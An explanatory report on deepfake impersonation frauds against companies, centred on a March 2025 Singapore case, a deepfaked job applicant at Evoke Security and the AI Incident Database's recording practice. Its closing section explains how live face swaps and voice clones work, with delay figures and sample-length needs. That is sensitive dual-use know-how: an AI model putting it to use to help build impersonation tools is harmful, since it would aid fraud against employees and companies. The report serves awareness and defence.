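# Deepfake impersonation of executives and job candidates: the company cases in the February 2026 reporting on the AI Incident Database

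## The February 2026 report and its two company cases

A deepfake is video, image or sound that AI has made or altered to make a person seem to say or do something they did not. Most reported deepfake frauds target the public through fake celebrity advertisements, but criminals also use deepfakes on the video calls that companies use to approve payments and hire staff. On 6 February 2026, The Guardian published an article by Aisha Down on the industrial scale of such fraud. It reported an analysis by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms that involve AI, and added two company cases. In one, a finance director in Singapore sent about US$499,000 to fraudsters after a video conference with fake senior executives. In the other, the chief executive of Evoke Security, an AI security firm, interviewed a job candidate whose face was artificial.

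The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the kind of machine learning behind most current AI. Finextra's *What are deepfakes?* applies the word to synthetic media based on a person's likeness or voice. A face swap is software that replaces the face of the person on camera with another face, frame by frame. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as mapping a victim's face onto an attacker's head in real time. A voice clone is artificial speech that software builds from recordings of a particular person to imitate their voice. An impostor can use either without the other. A job applicant using a face swap may well speak in their own voice, since the interviewer doesn't know what the applicant should sound like.

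People who write about hiring use "deepfake" a little more loosely. In guidance from the University of Maryland, "deepfake candidates" include both applicants who have heavily altered their appearance and applicants generated entirely by AI.

Business email compromise is a police category for fraud in which a criminal poses as a trusted business contact to redirect a payment. Despite the name, criminals now also do this by phone, chat and video. The Singapore fraud began on WhatsApp, and the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) calls it a "business-related impersonation scam", a term for much the same kind of fraud that doesn't mention email.

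### How an event gets into the database

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation that exists to advance it. Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher who started the database, is executive director. Daniel Atherton, who also teaches English at Georgetown University, is lead editor. According to the Responsible AI Collaborative (2022), the database opened to the public in November 2020 and was modelled on aviation accident databases. Anyone may submit material, but a great deal depends on Atherton, whom the site's leaderboard credits with 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors come next, with 156 in total.

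A submitted news story, court filing or official notice enters the archive as a "report", which means a piece of evidence. An editor then attaches it to an existing incident ID or opens a new one. The incident ID is the number of one event, and the editors write a short neutral summary to go with it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, have editors ask five questions before they open a new ID:

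- Is there a specific event, as opposed to a trend or a general risk?
- Can the editor identify an AI system in it, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did that system help to cause the harm?
- Did anyone suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

To judge cause, editors consider whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the main cause, and a criminal's deliberate use of a tool that worked as designed still counts.

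Failed frauds can qualify too. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a voice-cloning victim who is about to transfer money when a bank employee intervenes. This is a near harm because someone outside the AI system stopped the transfer. If a safeguard inside the system had stopped it, the event would usually not count.

Several reports can share one incident ID. A police statement, a newspaper story and a later prosecution over the same fraud would all have the same number, so more press coverage of an event does not raise the count of IDs. The numbers also follow the order in which editors process events, as Atherton (2025) explained in the *AI Incident Roundup* for April and May 2025, so a high number may belong to an old event.

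Most titles in the database contain a word such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purported", because the editors record public allegations without adjudicating each one. In the title of Incident 1276, "Ottawa Couple Reportedly Loses CA$177,023 After Purported Deepfake Elon Musk ...", "reportedly" covers the loss, for which the editors rely on a source, and "purported" covers the use of AI, which perhaps nobody has examined. Where a court or regulator has formally found a violation, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to state the finding directly. The hedges indicate what kind of evidence supports a title and don't mean that the editors disbelieve the story.

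### The roundup of 2 February 2026

Every few months Atherton publishes a newsletter that lists the new IDs and comments on them. The Guardian reported on the 2 February issue of *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which covered November 2025 to January 2026. In those three months the editors added 108 IDs, Incidents 1254 through 1361. Most concern recent events, though one concerns videos from the 2020 election in Delhi.

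Atherton put fraud first and called it "a default business model" in the heading. Impersonation for profit was the largest and most repetitive group in the batch, and most of it was fake investment endorsements. The method barely changes from country to country. A politician, newsreader or business leader appears to recommend a product or trading platform, a social network carries the clip to a large audience, and people who respond are led through a series of pages and messages until they transfer money. The fake endorsers include Thai news presenters, the Greek finance minister, the premier of Western Australia, the president of Cyprus and Elon Musk, who appears in five incidents.

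The largest sum in the titles is 500 million Swedish kronor, which 5,000 investors lost to fake advertisements. A British widow reportedly lost $600,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa, and the owner of a play school in Indore, India, lost 97,500 rupees, a little over $1,000, to an allegedly cloned voice. The titles also mention fake doctors selling creams and wellness products.

Atherton's explanation is economic. A fake only has to be plausible long enough for someone who notices it to act on it. Fraudsters can make such clips at low cost, adjust them based on what draws clicks, and use the platforms' own advertising systems to find an audience. Atherton calls the result "industrialized plausibility".

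This is an editor's interpretation of press reports, not a measurement, though it seems reasonable. The roundup gives no total for the fraud group (going by the titles, it makes up roughly a quarter of the 108) and no prices or success rates for the tools. The rest have little to do with fraud and include sexual images of schoolchildren, chatbots that gave dangerous advice, and robotaxis that passed stopped school buses. Some of the coverage made the newsletter sound more formal than it was. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026), published on 9 February, describes it as a study showing that deepfake fraud had "gone industrial".

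### What The Guardian added

In the next *AI Incident Roundup* newsletter, of 5 May, Atherton (2026) confirmed that Down's article had taken up the earlier analysis of deepfake fraud. The general claim that impersonation for profit has become routine and repeatable therefore goes back to the database, but the two company cases do not, since neither is among the 108 IDs and both had already appeared elsewhere.

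The Singapore case had been public for ten months by February 2026. Lee reported in *Finance director nearly loses $670k to scammers using deepfakes* (The Straits Times) that on 24 March 2025 a scammer posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational corporation contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and told him to join a video conference. The director sent over US$499,000, about S$670,000. On 28 March the Singapore police, with help from Hong Kong police, traced and withheld the money, and on 7 April they issued a statement about the case.

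The Evoke case had been in the news for only days. IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026) reported on 2 February that Jason Rebholz, Evoke's co-founder and chief executive, had advertised vacancies on LinkedIn in January 2026 and then unknowingly interviewed a deepfaked candidate for a security researcher post. A day later, ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, mentioned a suspected link to North Korean IT operatives.

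The two cases also differ in kind from the incidents Atherton found. None of the 108 titles describes an employee who paid on the orders of a fake superior, or a job candidate with a fake face. Business leaders do appear in the list (the mining magnate Andrew Forrest, the head of Miss Universe and, repeatedly, Musk), but fraudsters used their faces to attract the public, not to give orders to their staff. The roundup is therefore decent evidence that deepfake fraud makes up a large share of reported AI harms, but it offers little or no evidence about fraud inside finance departments or in hiring. The article needed its two cases to cover those.

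### Whether the database recorded either case at another time

Neither company case appears to have a record in the AI Incident Database, although the check is incomplete. Both are absent from Incidents 1008 to 1084, which the editors added in April and May 2025, just after the Singapore police issued their statement. They are also absent from Incidents 1362 to 1470 in the May 2026 newsletter and from Incidents 1471 to 1618, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed on 11 August. A record could still exist among Incidents 1085 to 1253, which date mostly from the middle and later months of 2025, or from 1619 onward.

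The nearest match for Singapore in the AI Incident Database is *Incident 982*. It describes the same method, in which scammers send a WhatsApp message, invite the target to a Zoom meeting, pose there as senior leaders and order a transfer of company funds. But it cannot be a record of the finance director's case, because it is dated 13 March 2025, eleven days before anyone contacted him, and its only source is a news report of a general warning from the Singapore authorities. An editor should not simply add his case to it either, since the guide allows a broad campaign and a well-documented event within it to have separate, linked IDs.

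The AI Incident Database has a record of an earlier case like Evoke's. The record's source is a CNBC story about Pindrop Security, a voice authentication startup, and a fake job candidate the company nicknamed "Ivan X". Pindrop's chief executive said the man used deepfake technology to mask his face.

Both of The Guardian's cases would probably pass the five questions. The Singapore fraud has dates, a sum and an official public document, the kind of source that Atherton and McGregor rank highest. The Evoke case looks like the kind of near harm that the Pindrop record already covers. The editors also accept frauds against companies. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database featured Incident 1798, on AI impersonations of executives that allegedly helped to defraud companies of about $129 million. If the two cases are missing, the most likely reason is that no one has submitted them. Atherton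 describes the archive as a fraction of what happens, so a case's absence from it is no reason to doubt the case.

### Who imitated whom

Only the Singapore fraud imitated executives. In executive impersonation, a criminal poses as a company's senior officer to get an employee to do something, usually send money. The fake has to pass for a particular person, often one the employee has met or at least seen. It also relies on the executive's rank, since a finance director who has doubts would have to question an instruction from the chief financial officer.

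At Evoke the impostor targeted an executive, Rebholz, by posing as a stranger who wanted to work for him. This is candidate impersonation, which means applying for a job under a false or borrowed identity, sometimes with an artificial face. The face has to match much less than a faked executive's does, only a CV and perhaps a profile photograph. A fake chief financial officer wants one large payment, whereas a fake employee could draw a salary and, in a security researcher's post, might get access to the company's systems.

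A defence against one kind of impersonation can be useless against the other. An employee who doubts a call from the chief financial officer can hang up and ring the number the company has on file, but a recruiter has no such number for an unknown candidate.

In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1421*, an applicant to a Japanese IT company reportedly used AI-manipulated video to pass as Kenbun Yoshii, a real IT executive in Tokyo, during a remote interview. The impostor used an executive's identity but was asking for a job, not giving orders, so this is a case of candidate impersonation, like Evoke's, rather than executive impersonation, like the one in Singapore.

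## The Singapore payment of March 2025, day by day

Almost everything known about the Singapore fraud comes from a statement the Singapore Police Force issued on 7 April 2025. The fraud ran from a Monday to a Thursday, and the fraudsters posed as at least three people: the company's chief financial officer, a lawyer and the chief executive. The police mention deepfakes only in describing the video conference on the second day. As far as is publicly known, the fraudsters otherwise relied on messages, a phone call and a legal document.

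### Monday 24 March: a message, a lawyer and an agreement

On WhatsApp, the fake chief financial officer told the finance director to attend a video conference on 26 March about a supposed restructuring of the company's regional business, and to contact an executive partner of a law firm.

Faking a message like this takes little skill. In similar cases, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies’ Senior Executives On WhatAapp* (2026), scammers set up an account with the executive's name and a publicly available photo. WhatsApp also gave the fraudsters a channel that the company presumably did not run and colleagues could not see. The restructuring story was plausible because real restructurings involve lawyers, secrecy and large payments, and a finance director would expect to hear about one before most other staff.

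The "lawyer" then phoned the director and told him that the project was important and had to stay confidential. The fake chief financial officer had told the director to expect a lawyer, so the call was not independent confirmation. It must have felt like confirmation, though, because two people, apparently from two organisations, had now described the same project.

Other fraudsters had used a second impostor in a similar way. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory On Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025), the official warning behind Incident 982, describes a scammer who plays the company's legal counsel "to reinforce the deceit" and sends documents to the victim's personal email address. In the finance director's case, the lawyer supposedly came from a law firm. That may have been safer for the fraudsters, since an employee might know the company's own lawyers but has no reason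 to recognise an outside partner's voice. They therefore may not have needed a voice clone for the phone call.

The fraudsters also got the director to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may have mattered as much as the deepfake. The Singapore Police Force says in an advisory that such agreements are meant to stop victims from communicating or checking with their colleagues. In the cases behind the advisory, victims discovered the fraud when they asked their real chief executive or supervisor about the project. The agreement therefore discouraged the question most likely to expose the scheme. It could also make a conscientious employee feel that checking, normally part of the job, was a breach of duty.

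The order of events also helped the fraudsters. In the police account, the director signed before anyone told him to move money. A request to keep a restructuring quiet isn't very alarming by itself, and by the time the payment came up, he had already agreed not to discuss it.

### Tuesday 25 March: the video conference

On Tuesday the fraudsters told the director that the conference would take place that day. The police give no reason for the change. It probably gave him one day less to mention the meeting to someone or notice that his real colleagues knew nothing about it.

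He joined a Zoom call in which the fraudsters used deepfake technology to impersonate the chief executive, "among others". Until then he had dealt with a chat account and a voice on the phone. Now he saw faces he presumably knew, including the chief executive's. If the WhatsApp message had struck him as odd, seeing the chief executive take part in the project would have removed much of his doubt. It would also have made the secrecy look like company policy.

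According to the Singapore Police Force, the director received the payment instruction through the video conference and later correspondence with the fake lawyer. The fake executives therefore had to be convincing for only one meeting. Afterwards the director was back in contact with the lawyer, who did not have to look like anyone the director knew. The police do not say how long the meeting lasted or who on screen brought up the money.

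### Wednesday 26 March: the payment

The director sent the US$499,000 on Wednesday, the day originally set for the conference, from his company's HSBC account to the account of another company in Singapore. He had a night between the call and the payment, so the pressure of a live meeting can't fully explain what he did. He must still have believed the story the next morning, and he had signed an agreement that kept him from checking it with a colleague, the obvious way to test it.

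The destination may have helped the fraud, because a payment to a local company looks more ordinary than one to a stranger abroad. But the money went to a money mule account. Criminals use such accounts, often held in the name of a real person or company, to receive and pass on stolen money. The fraudsters then sent most of the money to Hong Kong.

The police have not said who opened the account or how. An older case shows one way criminals get access to such accounts. In July 2025 the Singapore Police Force (2025) announced charges against the director of Neptun International, a Singapore company. He had allegedly agreed to incorporate it for an unknown individual, then handed over his login for Singpass, the national digital identity system. The individual used the login to open a corporate bank account in Neptun's name. In June and July 2022 an overseas company transferred about €4.22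 million to that account after a business email compromise. CNA's *Japanese firm transferred S$6 million in email impersonation scam* (2026) adds that Neptun was supposed to sell toys imported from China. A finance department that looked Neptun up would have found a properly incorporated local company with a real director, but would have learned very little about who controlled the account.

### Thursday 27 March: the second demand

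The next day the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, nearly three times the first sum. The director realised only then that it was a scam. He quickly alerted HSBC, which notified the police in time for them to have the money frozen.

It is unclear why the second request revealed the fraud when the first had not. Its size and speed are obvious possible explanations, and the finance director may also have asked somebody. According to the Singapore Police Force's March 2025 advisory, victims of this kind of fraud typically realise when the scammers stop answering or when the real executives say they never took part in a call. The finance director instead realised while the fraudsters were still asking for money. If they had stopped after the first payment, he might not have raised the alarm for days.

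The fraudsters' second request was perhaps less reckless than it looks. The two payments together would have come to about US$1.9 million (S$2.55 million), and other victims have evidently paid similar sums. The Singapore Police Force counted at least ten cases of executive impersonation on WhatsApp between January 2025 and late February 2026, with losses of at least S$13.5 million. That averages roughly S$1.35 million a case, about double what the finance director sent. His case fits the description, but the police do not say whether it is one of the ten.

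### What is not public

The police have left out a good deal, some of it important to anyone who wants to draw lessons from the case:

- **The company.** The police call it only a "multi-national corporation". HRD's *Singapore firm nearly lost $500,000 after deepfake video scam* makes it a Singapore firm in the headline, but its headquarters could be anywhere.
- **Its payment controls.** Nobody has said whether a second person had to approve the transfer, or whether someone did.
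- **The video.** It may have been live, recorded or a mixture. The number of people on screen is also unknown.
- **The faces and voices.** The police name no software and no source material, and do not say whether the fraudsters cloned any voices.
- **The culprits.** The police have not identified the people on the call or the holder of the mule account.

These gaps remain after the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, published a paper on deepfakes in September 2025. In *Three Deepfake Threats Financial Institutions Can't Ignore from Singapore's MAS*, Levin summarizes that paper and includes the case, but gives the same outline and does not name the company.

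The Singapore Police Force's March 2025 advisory offers a hint about the video. It refers to "live-streamed" Zoom calls in which scammers are believed to have altered their own appearance, which sounds like a face swap. But the advisory covers a group of earlier cases, and even for those it uses cautious phrases such as "alleged use of digital manipulation". The April statement on the finance director states without qualification that the fraudsters used deepfake technology, but it doesn't give the evidence. Investigators may have examined a recording, or they may have inferred that the face was fake because the real chief executive was not on the call. That inference would be fair, but it wouldn't show how the fraudsters made the fake face.

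There may never be a technical finding on whether anyone used AI. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in a July 2026 parliamentary answer that recognising AI-generated content usually takes detailed forensic work (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures*, 2026). Not every investigation needs such work, and it may not be conclusive.

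In May 2026 the police announced that they had footage of a Zoom call on which fraudsters impersonated Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other officials, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*. The method was similar to the one used on the finance director. Fintech News Singapore describes a first contact on WhatsApp, an urgent virtual meeting and forged non-disclosure agreements. The police have not announced that they have footage of the finance director's call.

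In April 2025 the police said their investigations were ongoing, and no arrest, charge or other update in the case appears to have become public since. The closest development was a joint operation by police in seven countries and regions, including Singapore and Hong Kong, from 28 April to 28 May 2025. The Hong Kong government's *Hong Kong Police conducts cross-border anti-scam operation with six countries and regions* reports 1,858 arrests in connection with 9,268 scam cases. It lists scam types including shopping, investment, rental and job scams, but does not mention the finance director or fake executives, so the operation should not be counted as a result in his case.

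The police may still be pursuing the case. In the Neptun case, the victim transferred the money in mid-2022, the police announced charges three years later, and CNA did not report the director's jailing until July 2026. On that timetable, charges over the finance director's payment would not come until 2028.

### Errors in later accounts

The police statement contains one plain mistake. It gives the original date of the video conference as 26 March 2024, a year before anyone contacted the victim. The year must be 2025, because on 25 March 2025 the fraudsters brought the meeting forward to that day. Lee, in The Straits Times, printed the date without a year, which avoids the problem. (The police's February 2026 advisory misspells WhatsApp in its own title, so a slip of this kind is not very mysterious.)

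Later accounts have introduced more serious errors, several of them about the victim. The police refer to the finance director as "he", but Aviatrix, a network security company, and an episode of the podcast Darnley's Cyber Café describe the victim as a woman. A week after the police statement, The Cryptonomist (2025) reported that the fake managers had persuaded "the real CFO" to pay, confusing the victim with the person the fraudsters impersonated.

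The most common embellishment is that everyone else on the call was a deepfake. Aviatrix and Darnley's Cyber Café both say this, and Tookitaki (2025), which sells software against financial crime, wrote that "none of the people on the call were real". The police name the chief executive and add "among others", but do not say how many others there were or whether every face was artificial. Everyone else on the call was probably involved in the fraud, since the fraudsters would hardly have invited a genuine colleague. But an accomplice posing as an investor or official whom the victim had never met could have used their own face.

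The stronger version may come from confusion with a Hong Kong case of early 2024, in which a finance worker sent fraudsters about US$25.6 million. Hong Kong police officer Baron Chan Shun-ching said of the call in that case that "everyone you see is fake" (Fortune, 2024). Aviatrix mentions the two cases side by side.

Accounts also differ from the police version on who did what. Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* opens with a deepfaked chief financial officer giving the payment order. In the police version, the fake chief financial officer appears only on WhatsApp, the only executive identified on the Zoom call is the chief executive, and the lawyer helps deliver the instruction. The chief financial officer could have been among the "others" on the call, but the police do not say so.

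Some changes would mislead a company planning its defences. Tookitaki says the director authorised the payment during the call, which leaves out the night in which he could have checked. The director noticed something was wrong and told HSBC, but AI CERTs says the bank flagged anomalies when the request for US$1.4 million arrived. The case is therefore no evidence that a bank will catch such a request by itself. Aviatrix blames the company's lack of verification protocols and training and estimates three days of downtime, but the police statement gives no basis for either claim.

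Other details have no visible source. Darnley's Cyber Café calls the restructuring a "confidential acquisition". AI CERTs asserts that the fraudsters cloned faces and voices in real time. The Cryptonomist and Darnley's Cyber Café both say that the fraudsters worked from public recordings or photos of the executives. That is plausible, but the police have never said where the material came from.

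## How a face and a voice are imitated on a live call

Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the chief executive on the finance director's Zoom call was a live impostor or a recording. A live impostor takes part in the meeting with a false face and voice, and can answer questions. A recording can look better because its makers have time to redo it, but it can only play what they prepared.

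A live fake usually needs one program for the picture and another for the sound. The two programs take different amounts of time, which explains much of how such calls look and sound.

### From the camera to the meeting

Two techniques can give an impostor another person's face on a live call. A face swap keeps the impostor's video and replaces only the face. Portrait animation makes a single still picture of somebody else copy the impostor's movements. Both begin by finding the impostor's face in the camera feed.

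To swap a face, the software also has to mark which parts of the picture belong to the face. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) draw this outline, called a mask, by combining a program that labels the parts of a face with another that locates landmarks on it. A hand in front of the face hides some landmarks, so the outline can jump between frames, which is probably one source of the flicker that appears when a fake face passes behind a hand.

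The software then has to separate how the impostor is moving from what the impostor looks like. Li, Pun and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming*, do this with two sets of numbers. One describes the expression. The other is a set of points in three dimensions that fixes the position of the head, and the software calculates those points as

new points = s × k × R + t

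Here k is the shape of the head in the still picture, while R, s and t are the rotation, size and position of the impostor's head. The fake head therefore nods when the impostor nods but keeps the proportions of the head in the picture.

Swapping a face is harder because the same part of the video shows both expression and identity. Some methods blank out the impostor's face and rebuild it, which loses fine detail such as small changes of expression. Others give the model the whole face, which preserves expression and lighting much better but also tends to preserve the impostor's own features.

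Luo and colleagues took 64 real videos, swapped in faces that resembled the original person to varying degrees, and measured the error that face-swapping models normally learn to reduce. Identity scores varied by more than 0.75 across the swaps, but the average error varied by less than 0.05. A mild blur, which left the person perfectly recognisable, produced an error of about 0.15. Training a model only to reduce this error therefore does little to make it change the person's identity. When the researchers removed a separate identity check from the training, the similarity between the output and the intended face fell from 0.57 to 0.24. On a call, a poorly balanced swap might look like a mixture of two people, or like the right person with a slightly wrong expression.

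Next, the software generates the new face. Older, faster methods do this in one pass, and most handle each frame separately, so small differences between neighbouring frames show up as flicker. Newer methods use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. They usually work on a batch of frames together, which makes the face steadier, but they need far more computing power.

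The software must fill in whatever its source material doesn't show. A still portrait contains no information about the far side of the head or the clothes below the edge of the picture. Li and colleagues found that areas like clothing could change in appearance over a long sequence unless the software kept referring back to its own earlier frames. The same weakness inspired early proposals for testing callers. *DF-Captcha (2022)* suggests asking a caller to turn their head to an oblique angle or press on their nose, because attackers would struggle to collect training data that covers so many unrelated actions. In preliminary experiments in *Deepfake CAPTCHA (2023)*, a live fake ran at 35 frames a second with negligible distortion, as long as the face kept facing the camera.

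A swapped face also has to fit back into the impostor's video. Luo and colleagues blend the two with a mask that has soft edges:

result = M × generated face + (1 − M) × original video

M is 1 in the middle of the face and falls gradually to 0 outside it. In the strip between, the picture is part fake and part real, which softens the edges along the jaw or hairline. The change is gradual because a sharp boundary would leave a visible seam. Everything beyond the strip is the impostor's own, including the neck, clothes, room and most of the hair. Someone imitating a particular executive therefore needs roughly the right hair and build.

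Finally, the finished frames go to the meeting software as if they came from a camera. The software ordinarily accepts any video stream that the user's computer presents as a camera, then compresses it, which can remove fine detail. According to *RTCFake (2026)*, calling software's built-in noise suppression and echo cancellation also often weaken or distort the traces that synthetic speech leaves.

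The generation stage causes the delayed start. Software that works in batches can't show anything until it has filled and processed the first batch, which in Luo and colleagues' system is a third longer than the rest. Many honest callers take a few seconds to appear too. Portrait animation can also distort the face at the start of a sequence. Li and colleagues saw such distortions when the face had to jump from the pose in the still picture to the impostor's pose, and fixed them by moving the face gradually from one pose to the other.

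### Fast or realistic

Luo and colleagues compared several face swaps on one graphics card of the kind found in gaming computers. Three of the results show the choice an impostor faces. Similarity is a score from face recognition software, with higher numbers meaning a closer match to the intended face.

| Type of face swap | Frames per second | Time for one run | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, one frame at a time | 28.6 | 0.05 seconds | 0.735 |
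| High-quality diffusion, not designed for live use | 1.8 | 44.9 seconds | 0.734 |
| Diffusion adapted for live video | 21.2 | 1.78 seconds | 0.577 |

The live diffusion system has the lowest similarity score of the three, but Luo and colleagues argue that these scores are not enough to judge which fake is most convincing. In their examples, the older method looked less realistic, and the slow one altered the lighting and the position of the head. Their system followed the impostor's pose, lighting and expression most closely.

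The software is fast because it generates only the area around the face, uses only a short stretch of earlier video and removes noise in 4 steps instead of 25. In tests on videos up to ten minutes long, which is long enough for a fraudulent meeting, the similarity score was almost the same as on short clips.

The delay is a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. At 21 frames a second, a run of 1.78 seconds processes nearly 40 frames, and the camera has to capture all of them before the run can begin. That takes about another 1.8 seconds, so the impostor's movements would appear on screen roughly three and a half seconds late. Anyone in a conversation would notice that delay, though a viewer of a live stream would not. When Luo and colleagues tried much smaller batches, each run took only 0.35 seconds, but the rate fell to 11 frames a second and the fake followed the impostor's head less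 accurately.

Similar caution applies to portrait animation, for which Li and colleagues report a delay of 0.253 seconds at about 16 frames a second, on a data-centre processor much more expensive than a gaming card. The 0.253 seconds is the time between one batch of four frames and the next. Each batch goes through four rounds of processing before anyone sees it, so the picture probably lags the impostor's movement by a little over a second.

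An impostor who wants to chat naturally is therefore likely to use the older kind of swap, with its flicker and weaker realism.

### The voice

Voice cloning software works in one of two ways. Text-to-speech software reads written words aloud in the copied voice, so a person or a program has to write each answer first. Live voice conversion repeats the impostor's words in the copied voice a fraction of a second later, which lets the impostor simply talk, interrupt and hesitate.

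Many systems of both kinds rely on a speaker embedding. This is a list of numbers, always the same length, that summarises how a person sounds regardless of what they are saying. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-VC*, cut a recording into very short slices and turn each slice into a list of numbers, h. They then take a weighted average:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The weights, α, add up to 1, and the software learns in training to give more weight to the slices that best distinguish one speaker from another. The result, c, is the embedding. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the embedding consists of 192 numbers, which the software calculates once, before the call starts.

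An embedding is a rather crude summary, so Zheng and colleagues also give their software a detailed picture of the sound frequencies in the recording. On a Chinese test, the similarity between the copy and the real voice fell from 0.72 to 0.61 without the embedding, and to 0.66 when the software could not refine the detailed picture as it worked.

Neither method gives the impostor the other person's manner of speaking. Li, Fang and colleagues designed their converter to preserve the intonation and timing of the original speech, because a conversation sounds unnatural without them. The impostor's rhythm, and probably accent, would therefore carry over into the copied voice, and the impostor also chooses the words. A colleague might notice an unfamiliar rhythm, accent or choice of words before noticing anything wrong with the sound itself.

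#### How much recorded speech it takes

Three seconds of speech can be enough to produce a recognisable copy of a voice, according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report (2026)*, which describes a text-to-speech system trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. *DF-Captcha* came with a demonstration in 2022 that already used only three seconds of a chief executive's voice.

A longer recording makes a better copy of a voice, up to a point. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested a Turkish system and found that 20 to 30 seconds of recorded speech worked best. About two minutes of additional training on one voice made the copy much more similar to the real voice than an instant copy was. The copied voice often skipped words when the system spoke them as a continuation of the recording. Using the recording only as a guide to the voice cut skipped words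 from 21.9% to 1.7%.

Most senior executives have given an interview or spoken at a conference, so thirty seconds of their speech is usually easy to find. The recording doesn't have to be in the language of the call. Zheng and colleagues converted English speech using Chinese recordings of the target, and Chinese speech using English recordings. These copies resembled the target's voice less closely, with similarity scores of about 0.5, but the words remained intelligible.

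These scores are only comparable within one test. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer (2026)*, the same system scored 0.944 with one speaker-recognition program and 0.766 with another. Listeners' ratings are easier to interpret. Zheng and colleagues asked 15 people to rate how closely converted speech matched the real speaker, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). The averages were 3.98 for English and 3.89 for Chinese. Listeners in such tests normally don't know the speaker's voice. The finance director presumably knew his chief executive's, but he wasn't on the call to judge the likeness.

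A synthetic voice can sound human without sounding like a particular person. In *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0 (2026)*, listeners preferred a leading commercial system to a new one for naturalness by 57.2% to 24.4%, yet rated the two almost equal for similarity to the speaker. Listeners also preferred synthetic speech to the genuine recordings 92% of the time. Some systems achieve this by making a voice sound like a studio recording, which can make it less like the real speaker's. It is slightly odd for an executive to sound unusually polished on a bad laptop microphone, but that hardly proves the voice is synthetic.

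### A delay budget for one sentence

Live conversion cannot be instantaneous, because the software needs to hear some speech before it can convert it. Zheng and colleagues publish each part of the delay for their system, measured on a consumer graphics card:

| Part of the delay | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Collecting the piece of speech to convert | 120 |
| A short overlap, to smooth the join with the next piece | 20 |
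| Waiting for a little of what comes next | 100 |
| Computing | 58 |
| **Total** | **298** |

The copied voice comes out about three-tenths of a second after the impostor speaks. The software doesn't fall behind as the call goes on, because it processes each 120 milliseconds of speech in 58 milliseconds. Two other systems in the same comparison had total delays of 282 and 501 milliseconds.

Li, Fang and colleagues built a voice converter that processes speech in 20-millisecond slices without waiting for later audio. The earlier live systems they list had built-in delays of 40 to 60 milliseconds. These figures exclude computing time, but on a server processor with no graphics card, the software converted a recording in about 6% of its running time. If the same ratio holds for a single slice, computing would add little more than a millisecond.

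The face swap also delays the picture, which has to stay in sync with the voice. The older face swap takes 50 milliseconds. If an impostor combined it with the voice conversion in the table, without correction the lips would move about a quarter of a second before the words arrived. With the live diffusion swap, the voice would arrive about three seconds before the matching picture. To sync them, the software has to delay the faster stream to match the slower one, which makes the total delay about 0.3 seconds with the older swap and about 3.5 seconds with the newer one.

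These delays add to those of the camera, the meeting software and the network. An extra 0.3 seconds before each reply would feel like a mediocre connection. With an extra 3.5 seconds, people would keep talking over each other, and the other side would soon ask what was wrong.

With text-to-speech, the main delay is typing, because an accomplice would need several seconds to type even a short answer. The system in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* produces its first sound 97 to 101 milliseconds after it receives text, and Saygili and colleagues reduced this to 32 milliseconds. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* describes a model that removes the need for typing by holding a spoken conversation by itself in a copied voice. It takes about 147 milliseconds to begin generating speech, but it may not answer questions about the company correctly.

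### The meeting of May 2026

The fake Zoom conference whose footage Singapore police obtained in May 2026 avoided nearly all of these problems because it was mostly or entirely a recording.

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim received a WhatsApp message that carried the photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, and invited him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email from a Proton Mail address then asked for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. It included a letter of guarantee that promised repayment within 15 business days, apparently on government paper and with the prime minister's signature. The victim also signed a non-disclosure agreement. He therefore knew before the call who would be there and what they would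 discuss.

The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes what the victim saw. The participants appeared to include Singapore's prime minister, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, another minister, officials from the central bank, Canada's foreign minister and an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates. Supposed representatives of BlackRock, the investment company, and of Dubai's financial centre also appeared. The victim was introduced as one of the private-sector participants. Various supposed officials then gave a briefing, and a deepfake of the prime minister gave closing remarks acknowledging the victim's attendance.

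The police identified three signs of fakery:

- The speech didn't match the speakers' lips.
- All the speech came from one Zoom account, whoever appeared to be talking.
- The background looked distorted and partly covered the Zoom logo, and neither lined up with the people in front.

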